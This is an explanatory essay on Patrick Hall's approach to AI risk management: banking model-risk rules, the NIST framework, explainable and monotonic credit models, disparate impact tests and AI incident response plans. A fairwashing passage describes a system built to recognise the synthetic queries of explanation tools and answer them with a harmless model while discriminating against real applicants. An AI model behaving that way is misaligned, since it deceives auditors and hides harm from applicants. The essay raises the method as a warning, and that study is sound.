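# Patrick Hall on AI Risk Management, Incidents and Red Teaming

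## Hall's career and the banking rules he applies to AI

Patrick Hall is a data scientist who teaches at the George Washington University (GWU) School of Business and advises companies on the risks of artificial intelligence. He argues that organisations should manage their AI systems roughly as large US banks manage the statistical models behind their lending and trading. A bank keeps a list of its models, has people other than the developers test them, records how they work and monitors their performance. Bankers call this model risk management. From 2011 the main US guidance on it was SR 11-7, a letter from the Federal Reserve, and in 2023 Hall was still recommending it to companies well outside finance. Bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 and left generative AI out of the new version, so it matters which parts of his advice depend on the old text.

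### From software to risk advice

Hall came to AI risk management by building machine learning software. He worked at SAS Institute, a maker of statistical software, from 2012 to 2016, and at H2O.ai, whose product Driverless AI automates much of model building, from 2016 to 2020. According to Hall's *Curriculum vitae*, he designed the parts of Driverless AI that explain models, debug them and test them for discrimination, and he led technical sales of such tools to US financial firms. In 2019 he co-founded BNH.AI, a Washington law firm that handled the legal and technical risks of AI. Hall, who is not a lawyer, ran the firm's technical side until 2023. Since then he has had his own consultancy, HallResearch.ai, which audits models for lenders and technology companies.

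Hall has taught at GWU since 2015. He posts course materials on the code-sharing site GitHub, including those for a class called Responsible Machine Learning. He also keeps *Awesome Machine Learning Interpretability* there, a public list of papers, software and guidance. He is president of the board of the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures.

In November 2025 the business school made Hall its first Chief AI Officer. The first duty it announced was to inventory the school's AI work (GW School of Business, 2025). A bank would also start with an inventory, but the school wants one mainly to find strengths and help colleagues collaborate. Hall's *Chief AI Officer Report* (2026), a set of slides from January, scheduled the inventory for March and a responsible-use policy for June. His first reading of the university's existing policies had found gaps on nondiscrimination and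 responsible AI.

### How a bank checks a model

SR 11-7 consists of a five-page Federal Reserve letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), and a 21-page attachment, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Reserve wrote the attachment with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. The attachment defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This definition is wide enough to include a method whose only input is expert judgment, as long as its output is quantitative.

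In the same document, model risk means the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. Even a sound model of mortgage defaults can lose a bank money if somebody applies it to car loans, or if borrowers start to behave differently from those in the data.

Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. The bank adds the model to an inventory, along with its purpose, its inputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it, the dates of past and planned tests, and how long the bank expects it to remain valid. One party keeps the inventory for the whole firm, so the bank can see risks that no single team would notice, such as five models that rely on the same data and could fail together.

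Validation comes next, and it has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators examine the design, the choice of variables and the data. They also change the inputs slightly to see whether the output jumps, since a large jump can indicate an unstable model.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** Once the model is in use, staff check that it still suits the bank's products, clients and market. They also track overrides, the cases in which a loan officer sets the model's answer aside. If overrides are frequent, or consistently improve on the model, it probably needs rebuilding.
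- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares predictions with what happened. In back-testing, it does so for a period that the developers did not use to build the model, and looks into any results that fall outside the expected range.

The 2011 guidance called for reviewing every model at least once a year and validating it again after any material change. It also scaled the effort to each model's materiality, or how much an error in it would matter.

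The regulators' guiding principle was "effective challenge", which they defined as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can find a model's limitations and bring about changes. They thought it depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with the number of models launched has poor incentives, one who cannot follow the mathematics lacks competence, and one whose memos nobody has to answer lacks influence. To provide that influence, the guidance gave control staff the authority to restrict a model's use. Banks were not to use a model with serious deficiencies, except under very tight constraints, until the developers had fixed them, and were to reject a model whose flaws were too deep to fix.

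The regulators said a model's documentation should be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates, its assumptions and its limits. They acknowledged that documentation takes time and that developers may not see its value, so they advised banks to create incentives for doing it well.

### What Hall would carry over

Hall's argument for using these practices outside banking starts from his frustration with AI ethics. In a 2023 interview, Fiddler's *Legal Frontiers of AI with Patrick Hall*, he argued that large organisations struggle with ideas such as fairness because people hold different but valid notions of it, which can prove incompatible when written as mathematics. He found risk management more tractable, describing it as "a pretty boring" and fairly mature field whose methods apply to aeroplane crashes as well as discriminatory algorithms. He also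 thought that commercial pressure to ship products quickly was the main obstacle to responsible practice and that regulation was the main thing speeding it up, which would explain why lenders were ahead of unregulated technology companies.

The practices he would carry over are mostly organisational. Companies should write clear policies and train people in them. Senior executives and the board should understand what the organisation does with AI and approve it. The people who validate models should have the same skill and standing as the people who build them. Because validation is tedious, companies have to pay for it.

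Above all, Hall wants one person in charge. He told Fiddler that at the largest banks, a single executive answers for model risk. This chief model risk officer has a large staff and budget, receives bonuses when the models work well, and can be dismissed when they do not. The officer reports to the board's risk committee, and the board makes the decisions to hire and fire. Hall contrasted this post with those of the responsible AI directors he kept meeting, who had no staff or budget and reported up through the technology organisation. He considered their posts useless, probably because a director who reports to the chief technology officer would have to delay the launches on which that officer is judged. Under Hall's arrangement, someone the technology side cannot dismiss would have the authority to restrict or reject a model.

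Hall told his audience that all of this was in SR 11-7, but only part of it is. The 2011 guidance called for independence, stature and authority, but it did not prescribe a single accountable executive. Banks could assign risk controls to individuals, committees or both, and senior management was responsible for running the system on the board's behalf. Developers could do some of the validation work, subject to independent review. Separate reporting lines were one way among others to support independence, which was to be judged by results. Hall partly acknowledged this earlier in the interview, when he corrected himself from "mandate" to tradition and added that regulators would have many questions for a large bank that did otherwise. His strongest structural recommendation therefore comes from the custom of the biggest banks, and it seems fair to ask how well it suits a firm of fifty people.

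Hall thinks the most direct way to make an AI system accountable is to tell people how it reached a decision about them and give them a timely way to appeal. He adds this to the banking guidance, which lacks it. SR 11-7 is meant to protect the bank from financial loss, bad business decisions and damage to its reputation, and it only indirectly covers harm to an applicant whom a model wrongly turns down.

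### The NIST framework

For organisations with no bank supervisor, Hall recommends the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It is voluntary, and NIST wrote it for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Its four functions correspond fairly well to what banks already do.

| AI RMF function | What the organisation does | Nearest practice under SR 11-7 |
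|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility, trains staff | Board oversight, written policies, defined roles |
| Map | Works out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | Statement of purpose, model inventory |
| Measure | Tests for the risks it has found and tracks them | Validation, monitoring, outcomes analysis |
| Manage | Ranks the risks and acts on them | Limits on use, redevelopment, rejection |

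The AI RMF's Govern function applies across the other three, much as governance does in a bank. The main difference from bank guidance is that the AI RMF covers harm to individuals, communities and society as well as to the organisation, so it includes harm to a wrongly rejected applicant. Its weakness compared with bank guidance is that no examiner checks whether organisations follow it.

Hall thinks NIST's recommendations, though not law, prepare companies for regulators who judge them by outcomes, according to the show notes for *Exploring the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (RMF) with Patrick Hall*, an episode of the podcast The AI Fundamentalists. He also trusts NIST because it has no profit motive and takes public comment. In the same episode, he said companies with "blame-free" cultures have the most trouble with the framework, because someone has to answer for documentation and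 honest model reviews. This applies the argument for a single accountable executive to firms that have never had one.

Hall's role varies from one NIST document to the next. He is a named co-author of SP 1270, a 2022 publication on bias in AI with Reva Schwartz as lead author, and of the 2023 glossary *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, with Daniel Atherton as lead author. His CV also lists him as a co-author, after Schwartz and others, of two 2024 planning documents for ARIA, a NIST programme for evaluating AI. It credits NIST alone for the AI RMF and for the 2024 profile that extends the framework to generative AI. Hall was a contributor to the framework, not an author. He chaired a session on its govern function at a NIST event in 2022, his firm supported the work, and GW School of Business describes his research as "supporting" it.

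### The cost of validation and the 2026 revision

The obvious objection to Hall's programme is that it is expensive and slow. A large bank can afford a department of validators as skilled as its developers, but most organisations cannot. Bank regulators have accepted a version of this point for small banks. The OCC's April 2026 bulletin, *Model Risk Management*, repeats an earlier clarification that its guidance does not require community banks to validate their models every year.

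On cost, Hall advises organisations to measure their risks and spend first on the most dangerous. He told Fiddler that nobody has the resources to manage every risk, not even JPMorgan or the US government. This advice is reasonable for a company with forty models, three of which could seriously hurt someone. It helps less when the company did not build the dangerous system and cannot inspect it.

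Under SR 11-7, a bank that bought a model from a vendor was to obtain evidence of how the vendor had developed and tested it, probe it from outside if the code was secret, compare its results with the bank's own outcomes, and have a plan in case the vendor withdrew it. Loan defaults take months or years to show up, so if the vendor changes the model every few weeks, the bank can only compare those outcomes with the results of a version that no longer exists. Each material change would also call for new validation. Chatbots are also hard to check this way because their output is text, and there may be no later event to score it against.

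Hall answered this at most indirectly in his 2023 remarks. He did not see how large organisations could use generative AI in high-risk work, given the controls it would need, and he thought most machine learning belonged in low-risk settings unless its users really knew what they were doing. This implies that an organisation that cannot check a system should not rely on it for anything important. The position is consistent but gives little help to a company that has already decided to go ahead.

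The regulators took a different route. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew SR 11-7 and put SR 26-2 in its place. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps effective challenge, validation, monitoring, documentation and the inventory, and changes much of what surrounds them:

- A model is now a "complex" quantitative method, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.
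- The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- The annual review has gone, and the timing of validation depends on the model. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, with suitable controls.
- Departing from the guidance will not in itself bring supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law.
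- Generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves) fall outside its scope, because the agencies regard them as novel and rapidly evolving. Other AI models, such as a conventional credit scorer, remain inside.

Another change affects Hall's argument about reporting lines. Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, "rather than on organizational structure". Validators still need enough independence to stay objective, and the agencies still warn about conflicts of interest between developers and validators. But a company that wants to keep its AI risk team inside the technology department could now cite bank regulators in its defence more easily than in 2023.

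The agencies left banks to work out suitable controls for generative systems, and the OCC announced that it would request information on banks' use of AI. On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows the wording of a recent executive order and refers to the same technologies as "artificial intelligence". The framework covers uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, so the OCC is not assuming that banks will limit AI to low-risk work. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework treats some principles of model risk management as instructive for these systems, but lets banks adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work where a model changes quickly or comes from a third party that updates it continuously.

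That document keeps much of what Hall recommends, including a complete inventory, named executives responsible for AI, and approval at set points in a system's life. It addresses the objection about speed partly by relaxing the independence that Hall considers crucial. It also sets no enforceable requirements, so each bank will largely decide how much independence to keep for its fastest-changing systems.

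## A credit model: readable models, explanations and tests for discrimination

Bank validators examine a model's design before anyone relies on its predictions. Many machine learning models are too complicated to examine by reading them, and much of Hall's technical work is about ways round this problem. The fullest account is the textbook by Hall, Curtis and Pandey (2023), *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications*. Its first part covers risk management, readable models, debugging, bias and security, and its second applies them in code, mostly to a credit model and a classifier of chest X-rays. A final chapter of advice, *How to Succeed in High-Risk Machine Learning*, describes machine learning risk management as being at its "very dawn".

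The credit example uses records of about 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan in 2005. The records include each customer's credit limit, six months of bills and repayments, and a few personal details such as age and sex. The model predicts which customers will default the following month. Hall has worked with the same records since 2018, and his earlier papers report results for several versions of the model.

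### A model that moves in one direction

A common choice for such data is a gradient boosting machine. It adds up the outputs of many decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions, and trains each new tree to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. The resulting model is often accurate, but it can give odd results. For example, it might rate a customer who is three months behind on payments as safer than one who is two months behind, just because a few very late customers in the training data happened to pay.

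A monotonic constraint rules this out. Let g be the predicted probability of default, a and b two degrees of lateness, and z all the customer's other inputs. The constraint requires that

if a ≤ b, then g(a, z) ≤ g(b, z), for every z.

So if two customers differ only in lateness, the one who pays later never gets a lower predicted risk. For an input such as income, the second inequality is reversed. During training, the algorithm discards any split on lateness that would give later payers a lower score, and limits further splits so they cannot undo the ordering. Every tree then satisfies the inequality, so their sum does too.

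Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, trained such a model on the Taiwan data. It reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.781 on the 30% of customers he had held back. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so guessing would give 0.5.

This model was a demonstration, and a bank could not launch it. Its inputs include sex and marital status, which US lenders may not use, because Hall used every column except the customer number and the outcome. He also took the direction of each constraint from correlations in the data, which can point the wrong way. Knowledge of lending would be a safer guide. The model was still complicated, with about 100 rounds of training and trees up to 15 levels deep. An analyst would know which way late payments push the score but could not trace one customer's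 score by hand.

### Three ways to explain it

Hall also applied post-hoc explanations, including a surrogate, which is a simple model trained to imitate the complicated one. His surrogate, a tree with three levels of questions, gave the lowest risk to customers who were up to date and had made a fairly large payment the month before. It gave the highest risk to those who were at least two months late, had also been late several months earlier, and had a smaller bill at about that time. The tree's R² was 0.86, so it accounted for 86% of the variation in the model's predictions. Hall warned that there are few theoretical guarantees that a surrogate represents the original, so analysts should always report its fit.

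A surrogate can also be local, as in LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single case. Hall tested LIME on simulated data, where he knew that four inputs mattered and eight were noise. For one case, the boosted model predicted 0.30 and LIME's linear model predicted 0.47. For another, LIME attributed the largest contribution to a noise input.

Partial dependence shows how the average prediction changes with one input. The analyst sets every customer's lateness to the same value, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. In the Taiwan model, predicted risk jumped at two months late and then levelled off. Plots for individual customers showed that this jump differed between the safest and riskiest customers, which suggests that lateness interacts with other inputs. The method misleads when inputs are correlated, because it can create impossible cases, such as a customer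 who is two months late now but was fully paid up last month.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide one customer's prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model has two inputs, lateness and the size of the last payment, and its average prediction is 20%. For one customer, the prediction is 50% with only lateness known, 26% with only the small payment known, and 60% with both. Lateness adds 30 points if it comes first and 34 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 32. The small payment adds 6 or 10, so its value is 8. Added to the average prediction of 20%, the two values give the customer's prediction of 60%. With more inputs, the calculation averages over every order in which they could come.

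The values always add up to the prediction. They are also consistent, meaning that an input's value cannot fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. But they describe only the model. A value of 32 for lateness does not mean that paying on time would cut the risk by 32 points, or that the model is right to give lateness so much weight.

### Reasons for a refused applicant

These numbers can help lenders explain why they turned someone down. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the Fair Credit Reporting Act generally require US lenders to state the principal reasons in an adverse action notice. Hall used Shapley values to identify three such reasons for a fairly risky customer in the Taiwan data: the latest payment was two months late, the fourth most recent was also two months late, and the third most recent payment was zero.

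Hall, Cox and colleagues (2021) write in *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* that the lender must name in the notice specific inputs it actually considered, but need not explain how or why they counted against the applicant. Regulators have suggested that more than four reasons may not be meaningful to a consumer. Such a notice lets people spot a mistake in their records, the first step in the kind of appeal Hall wants.

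Regulation B, which implements ECOA, gives two examples of how a lender can choose the reasons it gives an applicant, but the law does not prescribe a formula. The lender can compare the applicant with everyone who applied, or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Hall and colleagues thought both methods were broadly compatible with good Shapley explanations. But the usual Shapley baseline is the average over everyone, and an applicant who narrowly failed might get different reasons when compared with those who narrowly passed. They also warned that two similar models, or one model retrained on new data, can produce different reasons for the same applicant. Their suggestions included testing explanations for stability and using constrained models.

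### Errors that an average hides

About 22% of the Taiwan customers defaulted, so a model that predicted no defaults would be right about 78% of the time and miss every defaulter. Model debugging is used to find such failures, and one of its main tools is the residual, the gap between what happened and what the model predicted.

Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, trained an unconstrained boosting model on the Taiwan data and plotted its residuals against the latest repayment status. The model had usually rated customers safe if they had been paying on time but then defaulted, and risky if they were behind but then paid. Shapley values showed that it made these errors because it relied too heavily on the latest repayment status. The paper describes the model as explainable "but probably not trustworthy".

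A monotonic constraint would not necessarily solve this, because it fixes the direction of an effect but not its size. In Hall's 2018 constrained model, the latest repayment status was still the most important input. Better data might help more. The Taiwan records don't include income or employment, so a customer who has always paid but has just lost a job looks safe.

The textbook adds further tests in its chapter *Selecting and Debugging XGBoost Models*, named after a popular gradient boosting program. Hall and his co-authors argue that accuracy and AUC reveal little about fairness, privacy, security or stability. They also alter the credit data to simulate a recession, since a lender needs to know how its model will behave in conditions missing from the training data.

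### How explanations can mislead

Hall was more hopeful about explanation at first. In *Ideas on interpreting machine learning*, Hall, Ambati and Phan (2017) observed that regulated industries had stuck to linear models for decades, usually giving up "a couple points" of accuracy. They described models with monotonic constraints as highly interpretable and often suitable for regulated work, and thought good plots could increase understanding and trust.

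H2O.ai, where Hall then worked, built such methods into Driverless AI. It advertised the product in Hall and Gill's 2019 booklet, *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability*, promising interpretable models, post-hoc explanations and basic disparate impact testing that would let data scientists "establish trust in their work". Hall had a commercial interest in the idea that explanation tools work.

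The 2019 guidelines are more cautious. In them, Hall and colleagues wrote that explanations provide understanding, while debugging and discrimination tests provide trust. They also warned that a company can use explanations to disguise a harmful model, which researchers call fairwashing. One way is to search through many surrogates for one that imitates the model closely but looks fair. Another exploits the fact that LIME and some Shapley methods query the model with artificial records. A dishonest developer can build a system that recognises these records and scores them with a harmless model, while scoring real applicants with the discriminatory one.

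Explanations can also miss discrimination when nobody is cheating. If race is not an input, it has no Shapley value, so when postcode stands in for race, the explanation will show only postcode. The guidelines therefore recommend finding bias with fairness tests, then using explanations to understand it. By the following year, Hall was giving technology less prominence. *Responsible Machine Learning* (Hall, Gill and Cox, 2020) puts chapters on people and processes before the one on technology.

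### Rudin's objection and the cost in accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, went further in a 2018 paper, arguing that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would be the same model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Applicants in those cases are given a false reason for the decision. She also argued that complex models often have no real advantage in accuracy on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as credit records.

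Hall accepts most of this. The fourth of the 2019 guidelines calls for highly interpretable models wherever lives or critical operations depend on them. But Hall and colleagues saw no need to choose between interpretable models and explanations. They trained a single small decision tree on the Taiwan data and added Shapley values, so that a lender could see both the customer's path through the tree and how much each input contributed to the prediction.

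The example partly supports Rudin, though. The Shapley values gave weight to inputs that were not on the customer's path through the tree. The authors thought this would probably help keep notices consistent across similar models. But it could also lead a lender to cite an input the tree never checked for that customer, which fits badly with a duty to report what the lender actually considered.

The two also differ over what counts as readable. Rudin prefers short lists of rules or small trees. Hall includes boosting machines with monotonic constraints, though he and his colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that only advanced technical practitioners can understand them. The textbook sets a stricter standard. According to its chapter *Explainable Boosting Machines and Explaining XGBoost*, interpretation requires placing a result in the context of human knowledge, which technical methods alone rarely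 achieve.

Other critics worry that readable models predict less well. FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies technology in finance, notes that the structure that makes a model interpretable may also limit its ability to find predictive relationships. Hall's Taiwan examples are consistent with this. The small tree had an AUC of 0.74, against 0.781 for the constrained boosting model. However, the two models may not have had the same inputs, and Rudin's methods search much more thoroughly for a good small tree.

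Hall's most direct evidence on the question comes from *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow* (Gill, Hall and colleagues, 2020), which compared boosting machines and neural networks, each with and without constraints. The constrained neural network, called an explainable neural network, adds together the outputs of several small networks. Each small network takes in a single weighted sum of the inputs, so an analyst can plot its output as a curve.

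They used two datasets. The first was 100,000 cases simulated from a known formula, with 20,000 set aside for testing. The second was a sample of about 200,000 US mortgages from 2018, with 39,662 set aside. The mortgage models had ten inputs, including income and debt-to-income ratio, and predicted whether a loan would be "high-priced", meaning its annual rate was at least 1.5 percentage points above that of comparable loans.

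| Model | Simulated: accuracy | Simulated: AUC | Mortgages: accuracy | Mortgages: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting, unconstrained | 0.757 | 0.847 | 0.795 | 0.828 |
| Boosting, monotonic | 0.744 | 0.842 | 0.765 | 0.814 |
| Neural network, unconstrained | 0.757 | 0.850 | 0.865 | 0.871 |
| Neural network, explainable | 0.758 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.868 |

The explainable network lost almost no performance. The monotonic constraint lowered accuracy on the mortgages by three percentage points, which meant roughly 1,200 more wrong classifications in the test set. The drop in AUC was smaller, and part of the accuracy gap may come from the cutoffs, which the authors chose separately for each model. The choice between boosting and a neural network mattered more than the constraints did. The results suggest that constraints do not generally reduce performance much, but two datasets cannot show how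 much a particular lender would lose. The authors assumed that such small differences did not outweigh the benefits of a readable model. I think that is reasonable for a decision that someone may need to appeal, but a lender should still measure the loss on its own data.

### Testing for disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination in lending. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and is always illegal. Disparate impact arises when a neutral rule disadvantages one group much more than others. As Hall and colleagues described the law in 2021, a lender could defend such a rule by showing that it served a business necessity and that no less discriminatory alternative existed.

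A standard test is the adverse impact ratio, which is the protected group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. This is below 0.8, the "four-fifths" threshold that US regulators set for hiring in 1978. A low ratio does not prove illegal discrimination, but it is usually a reason to investigate.

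In the mortgage study, Gill, Hall and colleagues counted a prediction of a normally priced loan as the favourable outcome. For Black borrowers compared with white borrowers, the ratio was 0.776 under the monotonic model and 0.743 under the explainable network, both below the mark. For women compared with men, the ratios were 0.948 and 0.955. The explainable network was more accurate and had the larger racial gap, but it wrongly flagged fewer Black borrowers as likely to get a high-priced loan, 29.5% against 31.5%. It made fewer errors than the monotonic model for both groups, but the proportional reduction was larger for white borrowers.

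These results show that a readable model can still produce large disparities. The paper does not report discrimination tests for the unconstrained models, so it is unclear from these results whether constraints make disparities better or worse. The models learned from prices that lenders had charged, so they could reproduce any unfairness in those prices.

Different tests can give conflicting results for the same model. In the 2019 guidelines, a monotonic model of the Taiwan data had an adverse impact ratio of 0.887 for women, above the four-fifths threshold. But among customers whom the model rated as safe, women defaulted about 79% as often as men. In effect, women had to meet a stricter standard. Academic researchers often try to equalise error rates like this one, whereas US courts and regulators have generally looked at the gap in favourable outcomes. Hall and colleagues cautioned that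 choosing a model on error rates alone could widen that gap.

They were also wary of many technical fixes. Some methods use race or sex to adjust the training data or the final decisions, which ECOA generally prohibits, arguably even when the aim is fairness. Outside mortgages, lenders are not even allowed to collect data on race. The authors preferred to train many models without protected characteristics, test each one, and choose among those that are accurate and less discriminatory. In their example, they found several models that performed as well as the original and had less disparate impact.

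No such search deals with every source of bias. SP 1270, the NIST publication that Hall co-wrote, distinguishes three kinds:

- **Systemic bias** comes from the practices of institutions. If banks have long offered some neighbourhoods worse terms, their residents' records will reflect it.
- **Statistical and computational bias** comes from data or methods that do not represent the population. The Taiwan data cover only people who already had a credit card, so they reveal little about applicants whom banks had turned away.
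- **Human bias** comes from the way people think, as when a loan officer trusts a score too readily.

The adverse impact ratio can pick up the results of all three, but changing the model mainly addresses the second. In the chapter *Testing and Remediating Bias with XGBoost*, Hall and his co-authors accept that fair scores do not translate directly into fair outcomes, but they still think fair scores are better than unfair ones.

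The legal pressure to run these tests has weakened since Hall and his co-authors wrote. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact that July. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changing Regulation B to state that ECOA does not cover disparate impact at all. Disparate treatment remains illegal, and an executive order cannot overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate impact claims. Private plaintiffs can still bring those claims, and some states have their own rules. A mortgage lender therefore still has a legal reason to calculate the ratio, but a credit card company's reason now depends more on state law and the company's own standards.

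## Preparing for AI failures: incident plans, legal liability and public records

A lender that chooses a readable model, debugs it and tests it for discrimination will still refuse some people who would have repaid. Hall therefore wants organisations to decide in advance what they will do when a model fails. He developed the idea with Andrew Burt, a lawyer who co-founded BNH.AI with him and had earlier advised the head of the FBI's Cyber Division. They set it out in *What to Do When AI Fails* (2020), an article for the publisher O'Reilly. It appeared early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when models trained on pre-pandemic data were making predictions about a world in lockdown.

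### What counts as an incident

Burt and Hall gave three reasons why AI fails differently from other software, though they accepted that other large systems may share them. First, models decay, losing accuracy as the world moves away from the training data, even if nobody touches the code. Systems that keep updating themselves can be riskier still. Burt and Hall gave the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users baited into racist statements within a day in 2016. Second, AI systems are so complex that staff may never find out what went wrong. Third, predictive models work with probabilities, so they will sometimes be wrong even when they work as designed, whereas a wrong result in ordinary software is usually a bug.

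Burt and Hall define an AI incident as any behaviour by a model that could cause harm, expected or not. This includes wrong predictions as well as outsiders stealing data encoded in the model, whereas an incident in computer security usually involves an attacker. They argue that an unmonitored system is practically guaranteed to have incidents because small risks add up. If, hypothetically, each decision carried an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm over 50,000 decisions would be 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or about 99.3%.

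Taken literally, Burt and Hall's definition of an incident is very broad, though they denied that it was too broad to be useful. A credit model that is right about 78% of 10,000 applicants makes 2,200 errors, each of which could harm somebody, and no lender can investigate 2,200 incidents. Their answer was to count many events as incidents but respond only to some. A company then cannot dismiss a harm because nobody attacked the system or because the error rate was within the expected range. But the definition doesn't help staff decide when to act. Burt and Hall also moved towards a narrower one when they wrote that preparation could separate a "full-blown incident" from a manageable deviation, since under their definition a harmful deviation is already an incident.

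The broad definition therefore needs severity levels, such as those in the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*. The template's conditions for a critical incident include an unauthorised AI system receiving the personal information of 100 or more people. At every level, staff have an hour to notify the system's owner, who should, if possible, stop a system that is causing material harm.

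### How a second check lowers materiality

Burt and Hall proposed two factors for deciding how to respond. One is preparedness, or how far the organisation has anticipated and reduced a harm, for example by monitoring the model and letting people appeal. The other is materiality, which they calculated as the impact of an error times its probability. Sensitive data, threats to health and legal liability all increase materiality.

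Their example was a model that looks for malignant tumours in medical images. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model misses 10% of tumours and the hospital scores the harm of an undetected tumour at 100. With no other check, materiality is 0.10 × 100 = 10. If a radiologist reviews every scan the model marks as clear and finds 80% of the tumours it missed, the model still makes as many errors, but only a fifth of them leave a tumour undetected. The average impact of an error falls to 20, and materiality falls to 0.10 × 20 = 2.

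This works well only if the radiologist and the model tend to miss different tumours. Burt and Hall based their example on research into a real model that could perform well overall while consistently missing a rare but aggressive cancer. Suppose this cancer accounts for 40% of the model's misses, and the radiologist finds only a quarter of those cases. Then the radiologist also misses 42% of the tumours the model missed (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.2), and materiality is 4.2, more than double the earlier estimate. The aggressive cancer probably deserves a higher harm score too.

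The harm score is the weakest part of the calculation. Microsoft argues in its guidance on responding to AI incidents that severity "resists simple quantification", because the same model can make both minor and very serious errors. A hospital could still use rough scores to decide which models most urgently need a second check, but the difference between a 4 and a 5 would not mean much.

### The steps of a response plan

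BNH.AI published a free sample incident plan in 2020. In *Cyber Defense Magazine*, Hall and Burt explained that they had combined model risk management with ordinary computer incident response because neither was enough alone. The banking rules on model risk management did not specifically cover attacks or incident response, and standard security guidance could overlook an insider who alters training data or an outsider who sends the model an unusual number of queries.

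Suppose a lender finds that its credit model has started to approve far fewer women. The plan has six phases:

1. **Preparation.** Before anything goes wrong, the lender defines an incident, sets severity levels and assigns roles. *AI IR Checklist Preparation* (2020) also calls for a "kill switch", a way for customers to appeal and staff to override decisions, offline backups, and an estimate of what disconnecting the model would cost the business.
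2. **Identification.** Staff measure the disparate impact, check whether the inputs or predictions have drifted, and examine the residuals. They then classify the problem as a failure or an attack. In *AI IR Checklist Identification* (2020), failures include discrimination and unstable predictions, and attacks include poisoned training data and stolen models.
3. **Containment.** The lender follows a policy it chose earlier, either "watch and learn" or "disrupt and disconnect". Watching may reveal more about an attacker, but here it would mean refusing more women unfairly. Staff look for other systems that the model affects, and make a first assessment of legal liability. *AI IR Checklist Containment* (2020) lists the outsiders they may need to tell, including police, regulators, customers and public incident databases.
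4. **Eradication.** Staff preserve the training data, software and copies of the affected machines as evidence, recording who handled each item. They then shut the model down or replace it temporarily with fixed rules, human caseworkers or an older model they trust. Under *AI IR Checklist Eradication* (2020), they test the replacement for the original problem as well as for accuracy, because the older model might also disadvantage women.
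5. **Recovery.** IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, a 2023 article for privacy professionals that Daniel Atherton co-wrote, uses the same six stages. At this point, it advises companies to harden the repaired model and document its performance before returning it to use.
6. **Lessons learned.** The lender records what happened, updates the plan and rehearses the new version. *AI IR Checklist Lessons Learned* (2020) also suggests reconsidering whether the team had enough expertise in the field where it was using the model.

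Hall and Burt recommended incident planning partly for small companies that could not afford a bank's controls. Yet their checklists call for forensic investigators, lawyers and public relations staff, and the eradication phase is written for a company that can seize the hard drives. A firm that rents a model from a vendor can't seize the vendor's drives. It can still name a person in charge, keep a fallback and let customers appeal. These steps would give the lender's applicants much of what they need. Industry plans have since become more detailed. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2026) includes sample playbooks and a chart of who is responsible for each activity.

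### Lawyers, privilege and audits

Hall teamed up with Burt, a lawyer, because legal problems kept coming up too late. In Pondering AI's *Keeping Science in Data Science with Patrick Hall*, a podcast interview from his time at BNH.AI, he described how nobody would raise the law until the last stage of a project, when an attorney who did not understand the model would have to stop it. Hall had seen this from the technical side and Burt from the legal side. BNH.AI, which later became Luminos.Law, put both kinds of expertise on the same project from the start.

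An incident also raises legal questions that engineers cannot answer. Burt and Hall noted that the Federal Trade Commission holds companies to a standard of "reasonable" security, and that those that fall short may owe hundreds of millions of dollars. State and federal laws require companies to report certain privacy or security breaches.

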